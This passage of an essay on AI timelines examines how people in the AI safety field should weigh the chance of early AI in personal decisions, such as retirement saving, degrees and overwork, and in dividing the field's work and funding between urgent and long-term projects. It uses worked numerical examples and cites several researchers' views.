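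Forecasters can avoid some of this harm and still warn people. A forecaster who says "there is a one in three chance of this before 2028, and I expect it by 2035" has warned people that timelines may be short, and she will not look foolish if it hasn't happened by January 2028. She will probably get less attention than she would by naming a single year. It is hard to know how much less, because there is no version of *AI 2027* published under a different title to compare it with.

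## What personal sacrifices cost if AI arrives late

Someone who plans for early AI may give up savings, a degree or time with her family, and miss them badly if AI arrives late. When she makes these choices for her own sake, she should use her credence alone rather than her decision weights, because the leverage of her work doesn't affect how much money she will need when she is old.

The woman in the running example is right to give early AI 63% of the weight when she picks a project. But her leverage gives her no reason to save less for retirement than a colleague with the same evidence and no special leverage, because both will need the same amount to live on at 65.

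The same applies to her health. Suppose she is 30, expects to live another 50 years, and thinks early AI would kill everyone almost immediately. If she gives early AI a 30% chance, she would lose 0.7 × 50 = 35 expected years in a fatal accident. If she used 63% instead, she would count only 0.37 × 50 = 18.5, and might take up a dangerous sport she would otherwise consider too risky. She could do this without coming to believe that AI is near, just by using the same numbers for every decision.

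Her work and her own interests aren't entirely separate. Savings allow her to take an important job that pays badly, and a researcher who is ill does less research. She should count those effects as part of her work, including when she accounts for leverage.

### Ten years without saving

Suppose she stops putting $10,000 into a retirement fund at the end of each year from age 30 to 40. If investments grow by 5% a year after inflation, the ten missing payments would have been worth about $126,000 at 40 and $426,000 at 65.

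To keep the example simple, assume savings are useless to her if AI arrives early and keep their full value if it arrives late. Also assume she values a dollar at 65 half as much as a dollar in her thirties, perhaps because she will have paid off her home by then.

| | Her credence, 30% | Decision weight used by mistake, 63% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss at 65 if she stops saving | $298,000 | $158,000 |
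| What that loss matters to her now | $149,000 | $79,000 |
| What she can spend in her thirties instead | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Better choice | Save | Spend |

The two options are equally good at a credence of 53%, so the mistake reverses her choice. But if she valued a dollar equally at either age, she should save at any credence below about 77%, so using 63% would still lead her to save.

### Would savings be worthless after transformative AI?

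Savings would be useless if everyone were dead. Elon Musk has given a more optimistic reason not to save for retirement. He expects AI to create such abundance that retirement savings won't matter, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*.

According to Briefly's *Do you trust AI enough to stop saving for retirement?*, Business Insider asked seven experts on AI and personal finance whether people should keep saving for retirement. All seven said yes, because even if AI raises productivity and lowers costs, the benefits may not reach everyone. A column by Advisor Perspectives (2026) adds that if AI resembles earlier inventions, markets will keep rising, but probably not by enough to make up for how little Americans save. Retired people would still have to pay for health care and help at home, which need human workers. That scenario is closer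 to a world where AI arrives late than to one with transformative AI, but a person who stops saving would have to live through it if she is wrong about timelines.

Musk would be comfortable whether or not the abundance came. In a survey cited by Fortune (2026), fewer than half of respondents could cover a $2,000 expense from their savings. Those who couldn't would lose far more than Musk would if they followed his advice and the abundance didn't come.

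Early AI could even make savings unusually valuable. If AI did most paid work and people kept their property, someone who owned nothing would have no income from wages, while shares in successful AI companies might have risen enormously. Suppose the woman thinks that after early AI her savings are equally likely to be worthless or worth three times as much to her as in a long world. On average they would be worth 1.5 times as much, so early AI would be a reason to save *more*. If she then mistook 63% for her credence, she would save too much.

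But high returns may come when she needs money least. If goods become almost free, a fund that has grown a hundredfold may buy her little she couldn't have had anyway. Savings are most valuable if AI makes some people very rich and leaves others without work or public support. Whether the prospect of early AI should lead her to save more or less depends on how likely she thinks that outcome is, compared with extinction or shared abundance.

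She also needs a different probability from the one she uses at work. Her retirement fund has to last until she is 65, so AI could make it worthless in 2045 as well as in 2028. But AI could also arrive without making it worthless. If she thinks there is an 80% chance of transformative AI before she is 65, and a 40% chance that it would then make her savings worthless, her chance of saving for nothing is 32%.

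### People who have stopped saving or left university

Nate Soares is the best-known person to have stopped saving because of AI. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended, and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he still has the workplace retirement account he opened at Google but has paid nothing into it for about ten years. He thinks humanity more likely than not has less than a decade left.

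Soares may be wrong about that, but he is acting on what he believes, so he isn't making the mistake described here. Given the figures in the savings example, someone who thought there was a 60% chance they would never need the money would be right to stop saving.

Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) includes interviews with other people who expected AI to change their lives. Joshua Clymer had taken a gap year from Columbia University to work at the Center for AI Safety, and didn't expect to go back. He wanted to help prevent a catastrophe. He also thought AI was very likely to replace most jobs within two decades, so two more years of study looked like a poor investment. A colleague had left Stanford's computer science programme because AI was developing so fast.

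Sharon Korinek and her husband Anton, an economist who studies AI, were spending more on holidays and not saving for their children to go to college. "Our kids aren't going to college," she told people, most of whom thought she was crazy. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had also stopped paying into his retirement account, but because he thought catastrophes were fairly likely in the longer run and wanted money he could get at quickly. Keeping savings somewhere accessible makes sense at a much lower probability than giving them up does.

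All of these people described what they expected to happen. Someone making the error would think AI will probably come late but still stop saving, because her work matters most if it comes early. None of these reports describes such a person, so they are evidence that people change their lives because of AI, but not that they make this error when they do.

Surveys don't show how common this is either. The best figures come from the Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations*, which used a national survey of about 1,300 heads of household. The share of workers who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings in the coming year rose from 11% in December 2024 to 21% in December 2025. With other factors held constant, workers who worried about losing their jobs to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others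 to expect this.

Economists would normally expect worried workers to save more, but the Boston Fed researchers suggest that some may already have been short of money or expected to be soon. In 2025, 35% of workers who could afford less than the year before expected to save a smaller share, compared with 11% of those who could afford as much. The survey also asked about losing a job, which people can fear without expecting transformative AI.

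After Musk's remarks, Business Insider asked newsletter readers more directly whether they trusted AI enough to stop saving, and about 200 replied. According to Briefly's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?*, 6% said they would let AI take care of the future and about 94% said they would keep saving. Respondents chose whether to answer, so the results are weak evidence about the wider public. They also don't separate people who believe AI is near from those who only plan as if it were.

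### Ruling out a PhD

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development with the group PauseAI, has met people seeking career advice who think a PhD is "obviously" ruled out, as if they could have no impact until they graduate. She disagrees, because a doctoral student has some authority, usually some income, and flexible hours in which to organise other students. She did this herself at Harvard for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. She thinks the mistake comes from failing to consider how influence is spread over a career, rather than from beliefs about timelines.

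Suppose a student can either take a job that does one unit of good a year or start a five-year PhD. She would do half a unit a year during the PhD and two units a year afterwards. AI will arrive in either three years or 15. She has the usual credence of 0.3 in the earlier date, and her work has fourfold leverage if AI arrives then.

| Choice | Good done if AI arrives in 3 years | In 15 years | Total, weighted by credence and leverage |
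|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 3 | 15 | 14.1 |
| PhD, if she counts only the years after it | 0 | 20 | 14.0 |
| PhD, if she counts every year | 1.5 | 22.5 | 17.6 |

The job is very slightly better if she ignores what she could do as a student, but the PhD is about a quarter better if she includes it. However, a student who spends all her time in a laboratory on an unrelated subject might do nothing useful until she graduates, and then the second row is the right one. tlevin's calculation about a master's degree also depended on how much policy work the student could do while studying.

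These totals cover only her work. For the effect of a PhD on her own salary, or how much she would enjoy it, she should use her plain credence about timelines. Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative-AI team and has a PhD in AI himself, advises young people to think twice about a doctorate because AI "is going to be gone by the time you finish". His advice depends on a forecast, and a student should follow it only as far as she believes that forecast. Financial Express' *‘Law and Med school are no longer safe’* quotes him, but also reports that nearly 70% of AI doctoral graduates took jobs in the private sector in 2023, up from 20% two decades earlier.

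Some students drop out for reasons that have little to do with AI timelines. A computer science professor at the University of Chicago said that a student with no professional experience had recently dropped out to accept a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance. That student may have been right to leave even if AI arrives in 2060.

### Overwork and impulsive choices

If only a few years remain, stopping work at six can seem irresponsible, and leverage does give some support to long hours. A researcher who works 60 hours a week instead of 40 for two years does three years' work in two, if her extra hours are as productive as the rest. With the usual 30% credence in short timelines and fourfold leverage, the extra year is worth 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9 units. To cancel that gain, exhaustion would have to take away more than 2.7 years of her later work if AI arrives late.

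But she may be exhausted well before the two years are over. If she works 60 hours a week for one year and is then so tired that she does half her normal work in the next, she does 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 years' work, the same as she would have done at 40 hours a week. She then gains nothing even if AI comes early, and if it comes late, she also loses any work she is too tired to do in later years.

Overwork also differs from not saving because it harms her no matter when AI arrives. She may never need the pension she didn't save for, but she has lost her evenings with friends either way. Those evenings would be no less valuable if she were certain that AI was two years away, and if she expected to die then, they would be among the last she expected to have.

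In the essay *A defence of slowness at the end of the world*, Sarah, who writes the newsletter Longer Ramblings, describes moving between a Fast World, in which AI will transform everything within a few years, and a Slow World, in which she has plenty of time. She can stand the Fast World for "minutes to hours" before her mind returns to the slow one. She argues that people who work on AI risk should work in the Fast World but not live in it.

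Part of her worry is about other people. If a friend gets engaged, she wants to look forward with him to his decades of marriage, without silently counting down the time left. She also fears coming to pity students and commuters for making plans she thinks are doomed, which would be arrogant even if she were right. And she thinks believing time is short can lead people to make bad decisions, such as "money you wish you hadn't spent" or nights of drinking too much, and to overlook opportunities that take years to develop.

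Sarah calls living in the Slow World a form of denial, and says she wants to delude herself as thoroughly as she can. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in early AI can look forward to a friend's long marriage without deluding herself, because she thinks the slow future is the likely one. Even a person who expects AI soon could assume a long future at home without believing in it, just as she might assume a short one at work.

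The essay doesn't show how often people make choices they regret, and Sarah admits that others may feel differently. Thinking about short timelines has also made her appreciate the world more. She and Soares both refer to C. S. Lewis, who wrote in 1948 that he hoped people would be doing ordinary things, such as playing tennis, if an atomic bomb fell. Sarah takes this as support for carrying on as normal. Soares told the podcast interviewer quoted by Gioino that he would rather people were lobbying their governments for treaties.

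### Accepting a loss knowingly

Some people give up a pension for the sake of safety work. The woman in the savings example could give her $10,000 a year to a safety research group instead of spending it on holidays. Leverage would then matter, because the donation may do far more good if AI comes early. She may reasonably decide that the donation is worth being poorer at 65, just as people leave well-paid jobs to become nurses or teachers.

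Her expected loss is still $298,000, however good the cause. If she puts it at $158,000 because she used her decision weight, or at zero because "we won't need pensions", she has agreed to a sacrifice without knowing its size. No formula determines how much of her own comfort she should give up for a given amount of good to the world, but she needs the correct expected loss to decide sensibly.

She can accept such a loss for herself more easily than for a child or a partner who has different timelines. Employers should be careful for the same reason. A charity may be right to spend most of its budget on work that assumes short timelines, but that doesn't justify leaving its staff without pensions. If AI arrives late, they will still need to pay rent in 2060, however much leverage the charity's work had, and some of them may think AI is decades away.

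People who worry about AI sometimes ask each other whether they save for retirement, to check that they believe their stated timelines. That is a fair test of someone who claims to be nearly certain the world will end by 2030. But a person who gives early AI a 30% chance, and works on that scenario because she has leverage there, can pay into a pension without being a hypocrite.

### Steps that are easier to undo

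She can also reduce the possible loss by choosing reversible steps. If she stops saving for one year at 30, she will have about $53,000 less at 65, but she can make that up by saving roughly $620 more in each of the remaining 34 years. After a ten-year break, she would need to save an extra $8,900 a year for 25 years. It is therefore much safer to pause for a year and then reconsider the evidence than to decide permanently that she won't need the money.

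A student who wants to work on AI safety can ask for a leave of absence before she gives up her place. Suppose a degree would be worth $300,000 over her career if AI arrived late and nothing if it arrived early, and a year's delay would cost her $40,000 if AI arrived late. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will arrive early, leaving for good has an expected cost of $210,000, compared with $28,000 for a year's leave.

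That assumes she goes back. Clymer's gap year was reversible too, but he told Marketplace that he didn't expect to return. If the student has a one in four chance of never returning, the expected cost of her leave rises to about $74,000, still only about a third of the cost of dropping out. Her plans for the leave also matter. A student with a research job waiting can start at once, but one who plans to study alone and look for work could often do both while enrolled.

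Other losses are harder to make up. A couple who put off having children because they expect AI by 2030 may find in 2036 that it hasn't arrived and they are too old. If they would have wanted children in an ordinary future, they should estimate how likely that future is without letting the estimate depend on how much their work would matter if timelines were short.

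## Turning advice for the whole field into advice for each person

If the leverage argument is right, the people who work on AI risk should, as a group, do more to prepare for early AI than its probability alone would justify. Someone who accepts this may conclude that she should prepare for early AI herself. This is a fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a whole is true of each part. A hospital needs more nurses than anaesthetists, but if every recruit trained as a nurse for that reason, nobody could have an operation.

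She can make this mistake even if she avoids all the others. She might have the right credence and judge her leverage and the downsides correctly, but still leave out what everyone else in the field is doing.

### A field of 100 people

Suppose a field has 100 equally able people. Each can do urgent work, which is useful only if AI arrives early, or slow work, which is useful only if it arrives late. They all share the credence of 0.3 and the fourfold leverage of the running example, so urgent work has a weight of 1.2 and slow work a weight of 0.7. Suppose also that the value of each kind of work grows with the square root of the number of people doing it, so that four times as many people achieve twice as much. If *n* people do urgent work, then:

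total value = 1.2 × √n + 0.7 × √(100 − n)

| People on urgent work | People on slow work | Total value | Added by one more person on urgent work | Added by one more person on slow work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 12.0 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| 90 | 10 | 13.6 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 75 | 25 | 13.9 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 50 | 13.4 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 70 | 12.4 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 100 | 7.0 | 1.20 | 0.03 |

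If each person picks the larger of 1.2 and 0.7, all 100 do urgent work and the total is 12. The first person to switch to slow work adds 0.7 and reduces the value of urgent work by only 0.06, because 99 people get almost as much urgent work done as 100. More people should switch until about 75 do urgent work and 25 do slow work, which brings the total to 13.9. Even if they ignored leverage and split by probability alone, with 30 on urgent work and 70 on slow work, the total would be slightly higher than if everyone did urgent work.

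They used the wrong pair of numbers. The first person to do urgent work adds 1.2, and the first to do slow work adds 0.7, but someone joining a field of 100 needs to know what the next person would add.

The best split depends on how quickly returns diminish. With the logarithmic returns that Cotton-Barratt assumed, it matches the decision weights, 63 to 37. If value grew with the number of people raised to the power of 0.8, returns would diminish more slowly, and the best split would be about 94 to 6. Having everyone do urgent work would then lose only about 1% of the value. If returns didn't diminish at all, everyone should do urgent work, and each person could correctly infer what to do from what the field should do. Anyone who defends that inference therefore has to argue that the hundredth person on urgent work is nearly as useful as the first.

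### Personal fit

At the best split, one more person adds about 0.07 whichever kind of work she chooses. Timelines and leverage determine that split, but once the field has reached it, they are no longer a reason to prefer either kind, so the next person should choose the work she is better at.

Suppose a 101st person joins who is three times as good at slow work as everyone else and average at urgent work. She adds 0.20 if she does slow work and 0.07 if she does urgent work. If she follows the advice that the field should lean towards early AI, she loses two thirds of her impact. She should do urgent work only if fewer than 25 of the other 100 people are doing it.

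A smaller advantage can matter too. At the best split, someone who is one and a half times as good at slow work would achieve about 50% more by doing it than by doing urgent work. But she might choose urgent work if she multiplies 0.7 by 1.5 and gets 1.05, which is less than 1.2.

If people differ enough, the best split changes. Suppose 50 of the 100 are twice as good at urgent work as at slow work, and the other 50 are twice as good at slow work as at urgent work. If everyone does what they are good at, each group does the work of 100 ordinary people and the total is 12 + 7 = 19. If a planner instead assigns 75 people to urgent work and 25 to slow work without considering their strengths, the total is about 17. The best arrangement here puts half the field on slow work, even though early AI has most of the weight.

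The total also changes little near the best split. In the original example, putting anywhere from 50 to 90 people on urgent work gives a total within 4% of the best. A person can usually choose without knowing whether the field has 70 or 80 people on urgent work, but she should take into account being twice as good at one kind of work as the other.

### Funders who all back the same projects

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that funders can make this mistake even if everyone's timelines are correct. Each funder pays for the few projects that matter most according to the shared view, without checking what the others are funding. If the shared view is that AGI will probably come soon, the top projects are ones that help within ten years, and a project that would help in thirty gets no money.

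Suppose a first grant to the best urgent project would do 12 units of good, and a first grant to the best slow project would do 7. The first funder should choose the urgent project. But if returns diminish as before, a second grant to that project would add only 5, so the second funder should choose the slow one. If ten funders all back the urgent project because it ranks first, they do 38 units of good in total. They would do 44 if three of them backed the slow project instead.

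This works only if urgent projects overlap, so that each grant makes the next less valuable. If ten unrelated urgent projects are all better than the best slow project, ten funders who each back a different one have made no mistake. Projects in a small field often do overlap. For example, a third organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities will repeat some of what two others have done. A very large funder is less likely to make the mistake than a small one, because it can see where its earlier grants have gone.

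Benson-Tilsen thinks the neglect of slow projects reinforces itself. People don't propose them because they don't expect to get funding. Funders then see no good proposals for slow projects, which doesn't trouble them because they expect AGI soon. He gives no grant data, but if he is right, a funder can't take the lack of good proposals as evidence that slow work is a poor investment. She could test his explanation by advertising a grant for work that takes ten years and counting the serious applications.

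He favours research on making people more intelligent as one of the slow projects. He thinks enhanced humans might work out how to control AGI if ordinary humans can't do it in time. In that case, having them a year sooner would be almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year. The proposal may seem far-fetched to readers, but it is the kind that would get no funding because everyone would rank it below the urgent projects.

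He also advises people who can't do anything useful if AGI comes within five years not to spend those years feeling bad about it, and to work on something that would help in twenty or fifty years. A first-year biology student who is told that the next two years are decisive may believe it and still have nothing to contribute in that time.

### Hedging and betting

Toby Ord lists more familiar kinds of slow work in *Broad timelines*. All of them can pay off well, but only after a number of years:

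- starting a research field, an organisation or a movement
- foundational research
- writing a book
- a PhD or a major career change
- rising through a government or another large organisation
- training students in AI safety or governance

Ord says most of these slower options will look worse than quicker ones if a person counts only her impact over the next three years. He thinks the AI safety community probably underrates work that needs five years or more.

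He distinguishes between hedging against early AI and betting on it. A field hedges when it gives an unlikely scenario some extra effort, and bets when it stakes most of its effort on that scenario. He strongly recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge more. But he thinks the people who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly, and suspects that some of them are betting. He isn't sure, because it is hard to know about all the work being done in the field.

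By that definition, the best split in the example is a bet, because 75 of the 100 people prepare for something with a probability of 30%. So betting isn't always an error. With fourfold leverage and square-root returns, more than half the field should do urgent work whenever early AI is more than 20% likely. Ord's probability for the next five years is about 20%, which would make the best split 50 to 50. He could therefore reasonably call a field with 75 people on urgent work unbalanced, while someone with the same view of leverage but a probability of 30% would think the split was right.

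Whether the advice is good also depends on which group it is for. Ord thinks that the world is doing too little about early AI, and that the people who care most about it may be doing too little about late AI. If a civil servant and a safety researcher both read that "we" should take early AI more seriously, that might be good advice for the civil servant's department but not for the researcher's field.

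Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, summarises Ord's solution as specialisation. Governments and the safety community should make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible period, but individuals don't each need to hedge. People who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution or become influential over a decade shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first. The mistake is to treat one period as certain and let everyone prepare only for that one.

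In Ord's example, a town beside a volcano needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and earthworks to divert the lava in case it comes late. Engineers can build the earthworks while other people arrange the buses, so no resident needs to split the week between the two.

For a person who could start either equally soon, slow work still has to be much better than urgent work to be worth choosing. Ord suggests that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value because AI could arrive first, and that this hardly matters if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good. If the slow project has a 50% chance of being too late, and a quick project helps whenever AI arrives but does four times as much good if AI arrives early, the slow project has to do more than five times as much good as the quick one would if AI arrives late. Before relying on a factor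 of ten, the person should ask someone who doesn't stand to enjoy the project whether that factor is realistic.

A field that divides its work this way has to accept that many of its members will prepare for something that doesn't happen. Cotton-Barratt thought people might avoid urgent work because it would probably look like a waste afterwards. According to Wiblin, Ord thinks people also avoid slow work because they imagine feeling like a "chump" when AI makes it obsolete. In the example, either 25 or 75 of the 100 people will feel that way even though the field made the right choice.

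### The case for most people doing urgent work

Ryan Greenblatt's advice that most people should focus on short timelines isn't an example of the fallacy of division, because "most people" describes a split of the field and allows exceptions. He also thinks early AI is much more likely than Ord does, and with fourfold leverage that difference greatly changes the best split.

| Credence in early AI | Best number of 100 on urgent work, square-root returns | Best number of 100 on urgent work, logarithmic returns | Value lost if all 100 do urgent work, square-root returns |
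|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 31 | 59% |
| 20% | 50 | 50 | 29% |
| 30% | 75 | 63 | 14% |
| 50% | 94 | 80 | 3% |
| 65% | 98 | 88 | 1% |

Greenblatt gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years. If that is the event that matters, 80 to 94 people out of 100 should do urgent work. Assuming square-root returns, the field would lose only 3% if it advised everyone to do urgent work and they all did. It would lose even less by the estimate of someone who gives a 65% chance, the top of the range in the November forecasts. If urgent work also keeps some of its value when AI arrives late, as Greenblatt expects, even more people should do it.

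So the error is serious for people who give early AI a 10–30% chance and minor for people who already expect it. But many people who use the leverage argument are in the first group, and they need the argument because they don't think early AI is likely.

Even for someone who agrees with Greenblatt, the best choice depends on how many people are already doing urgent work. If 94 people should be doing it and 97 are, the next person should do slow work unless she is clearly better at urgent work.

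Another reader who replied to Ord thought the field was hedging badly against *early* AI. They agreed that people should have broad timelines, but argued that a lot of research on problems other than alignment (getting AI to do what its developers intend) assumes long timelines. They had seen almost no reports on how to solve these other problems if timelines were short, and thought the best answer in that case was to pause AI development. They also thought too much effort was going into alignment compared with delaying advanced AI, since a short deadline makes alignment less likely to succeed.

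Like Ord's suspicion, this is one person's impression. Both could be right, because alignment researchers might plan mostly for early AI while others, for example those who study the moral status of AI systems, assume they have decades. If so, "the field should do more for early AI" would be bad advice for the alignment researchers and good advice for the others.

tlevin takes a position between them. After calculating that 44% of the leverage-weighted importance of decisions falls before 2029, he says in Multiplier that he isn't sure the field's actual distribution is far from his figures. If it isn't, the last person to choose a slow strategy and the last to choose an urgent one should be achieving about the same amount. A student choosing between a policy job and a master's degree should then go mainly by her own fit. In tlevin's example the job wins easily, but he chose the numbers for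 one imaginary student, so the result isn't advice for students in general. tlevin says as much himself, though he probably won't go back to his own master's after a four-year leave of absence.

### How the field divides its work

The available figures don't show which of these people is right about the present split, because they don't sort work by the AI arrival date it is based on. In 2025, the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of the 1,100 did technical research and 500 did other work. The technical count includes both urgent and long-term research, such as trying to catch today's models lying and developing a mathematical theory of agency for the 2040s.

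Counts of conference papers have the same problem. The number of safety papers accepted at a group of AI conferences rose from 9 in 2019 to 370 in 2024, or from 0.3% to 4.2% of all accepted papers. That suggests safety research as a whole is less neglected than it was, but it doesn't show which timelines the researchers had in mind.

In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated when AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 25% chance of this by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. With fourfold leverage, a 25% chance would justify putting about 57–64% of the field's work into preparing for arrival by 2030, which would leave more than a third for later dates.

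These answers are a limited guide to what the field should do. The organisers chose whom to invite, and one reader complained that the guests shared much the same outlook. The guests also answered months before the November forecasts. The survey covered which risks and kinds of work deserved more resources, but not how much work should assume an early date. People who expected AI after 2032 leaned towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those with earlier dates leaned towards spending more. So timelines seem to affect where leaders want resources to go, but preferring to spend on one risk over another doesn't show how to divide resources between urgent and slow work.

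Nobody appears to have published a breakdown of staff or grants by when the work is supposed to produce results. Ord says he sees many more appeals for work on very short timelines than for work on long ones. But people may make such appeals because a job is short-staffed, so the number of appeals could mean that urgent work has too many people or too few.

Funders could easily collect better evidence by asking each applicant when the project would first be useful, and how much of its value would remain if AI arrived before that date or ten years after it. Many projects would be useful in more than one period, so the answers would overlap, but a funder would at least notice if 95% of her grants were worthless after 2030.

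### Assuming that others have early AI covered

People can also make the opposite mistake. Someone who hears that the field is already focused on early AI may decide that enough other people are doing urgent work and that she can do slow work. If all 100 people in the example reasoned this way, nobody would do urgent work and the total would be 7, much worse than if they all did urgent work. The first person to switch back to urgent work would add 1.2 to the total and reduce the value of slow work by less than 0.04.

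The less extreme version is more likely. Suppose 90 people are doing urgent work, and a persuasive essay convinces them that this is too many. Ideally 15 would switch, but they all read the same essay. If 40 switch, the split becomes 50 to 50 and the total falls from 13.6 to 13.4, so the field would have been better off without the essay even though its advice was true.

The field can avoid this if people don't all respond in the same way. Those with the greatest advantage in slow work should move first, and the others should wait to see how many have moved. Career advisers are well placed to help, because they talk to many people who don't talk to one another. An adviser who tells all 200 of her clients to prepare for early AI, or all 200 to stop, will create the problem herself. Ord says that advisers, funders and movement builders have a special responsibility for the balance of the field's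 whole portfolio.

A person may also have a job that nobody else can do. Ord says in the interview with Wiblin that governments give substantially too little attention to the possibility of AI arriving early, and that this is a bigger mistake than overconfidence among his friends and colleagues. No number of safety researchers can write a government's emergency plans, so a minister's adviser would misjudge his own position if he read that they are obsessed with 2028 and concluded that early AI has plenty of attention.

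### When advice for the field applies to one person

A person can sometimes infer what she should do directly from what the field needs, but only if the field is far below its best allocation and she suits the work it lacks. Suppose only 10 of the 100 people are doing urgent work. One more person on urgent work would add 0.19, compared with 0.04 for one more on slow work, so anyone who is less than about five times as good at slow work as at urgent work should choose urgent work. That includes nearly everybody, so blanket advice would do little harm.

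The advice would get worse as people followed it. Once 65 people had switched, the field would have 75 on urgent work, and the 66th should no longer switch unless the work suited her better. Advice like this can be right when someone first gives it and wrong a few years later, even if nobody's timelines have changed. A student who finds a ten-year-old post saying that hardly anyone is preparing for early AI should check whether that is still true.

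The inference is also safer for someone who controls a large part of the field's resources. A foundation that provides most of the money is in nearly the same position as the field, so advice for the field applies to it too. But that advice is to divide the money, perhaps 75 to 25, rather than spend all of it on early AI.

Most people have little influence over the split and little good information about it, but they can still learn something about their own options. If a safety group has 200 strong applicants for one urgent post, the person it hires adds only the difference between herself and the next best candidate. If a professor wants to start a ten-year research programme and has found nobody able to run it, someone who could run it well may add most of the programme's value. It could just as easily be the other way round, with an AI company unable to fill an urgent security job while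 dozens of people compete for a fellowship on the long-term future. In either case, someone choosing between the two learns more from asking who would do the work if she didn't than from knowing which world has the greater weight.
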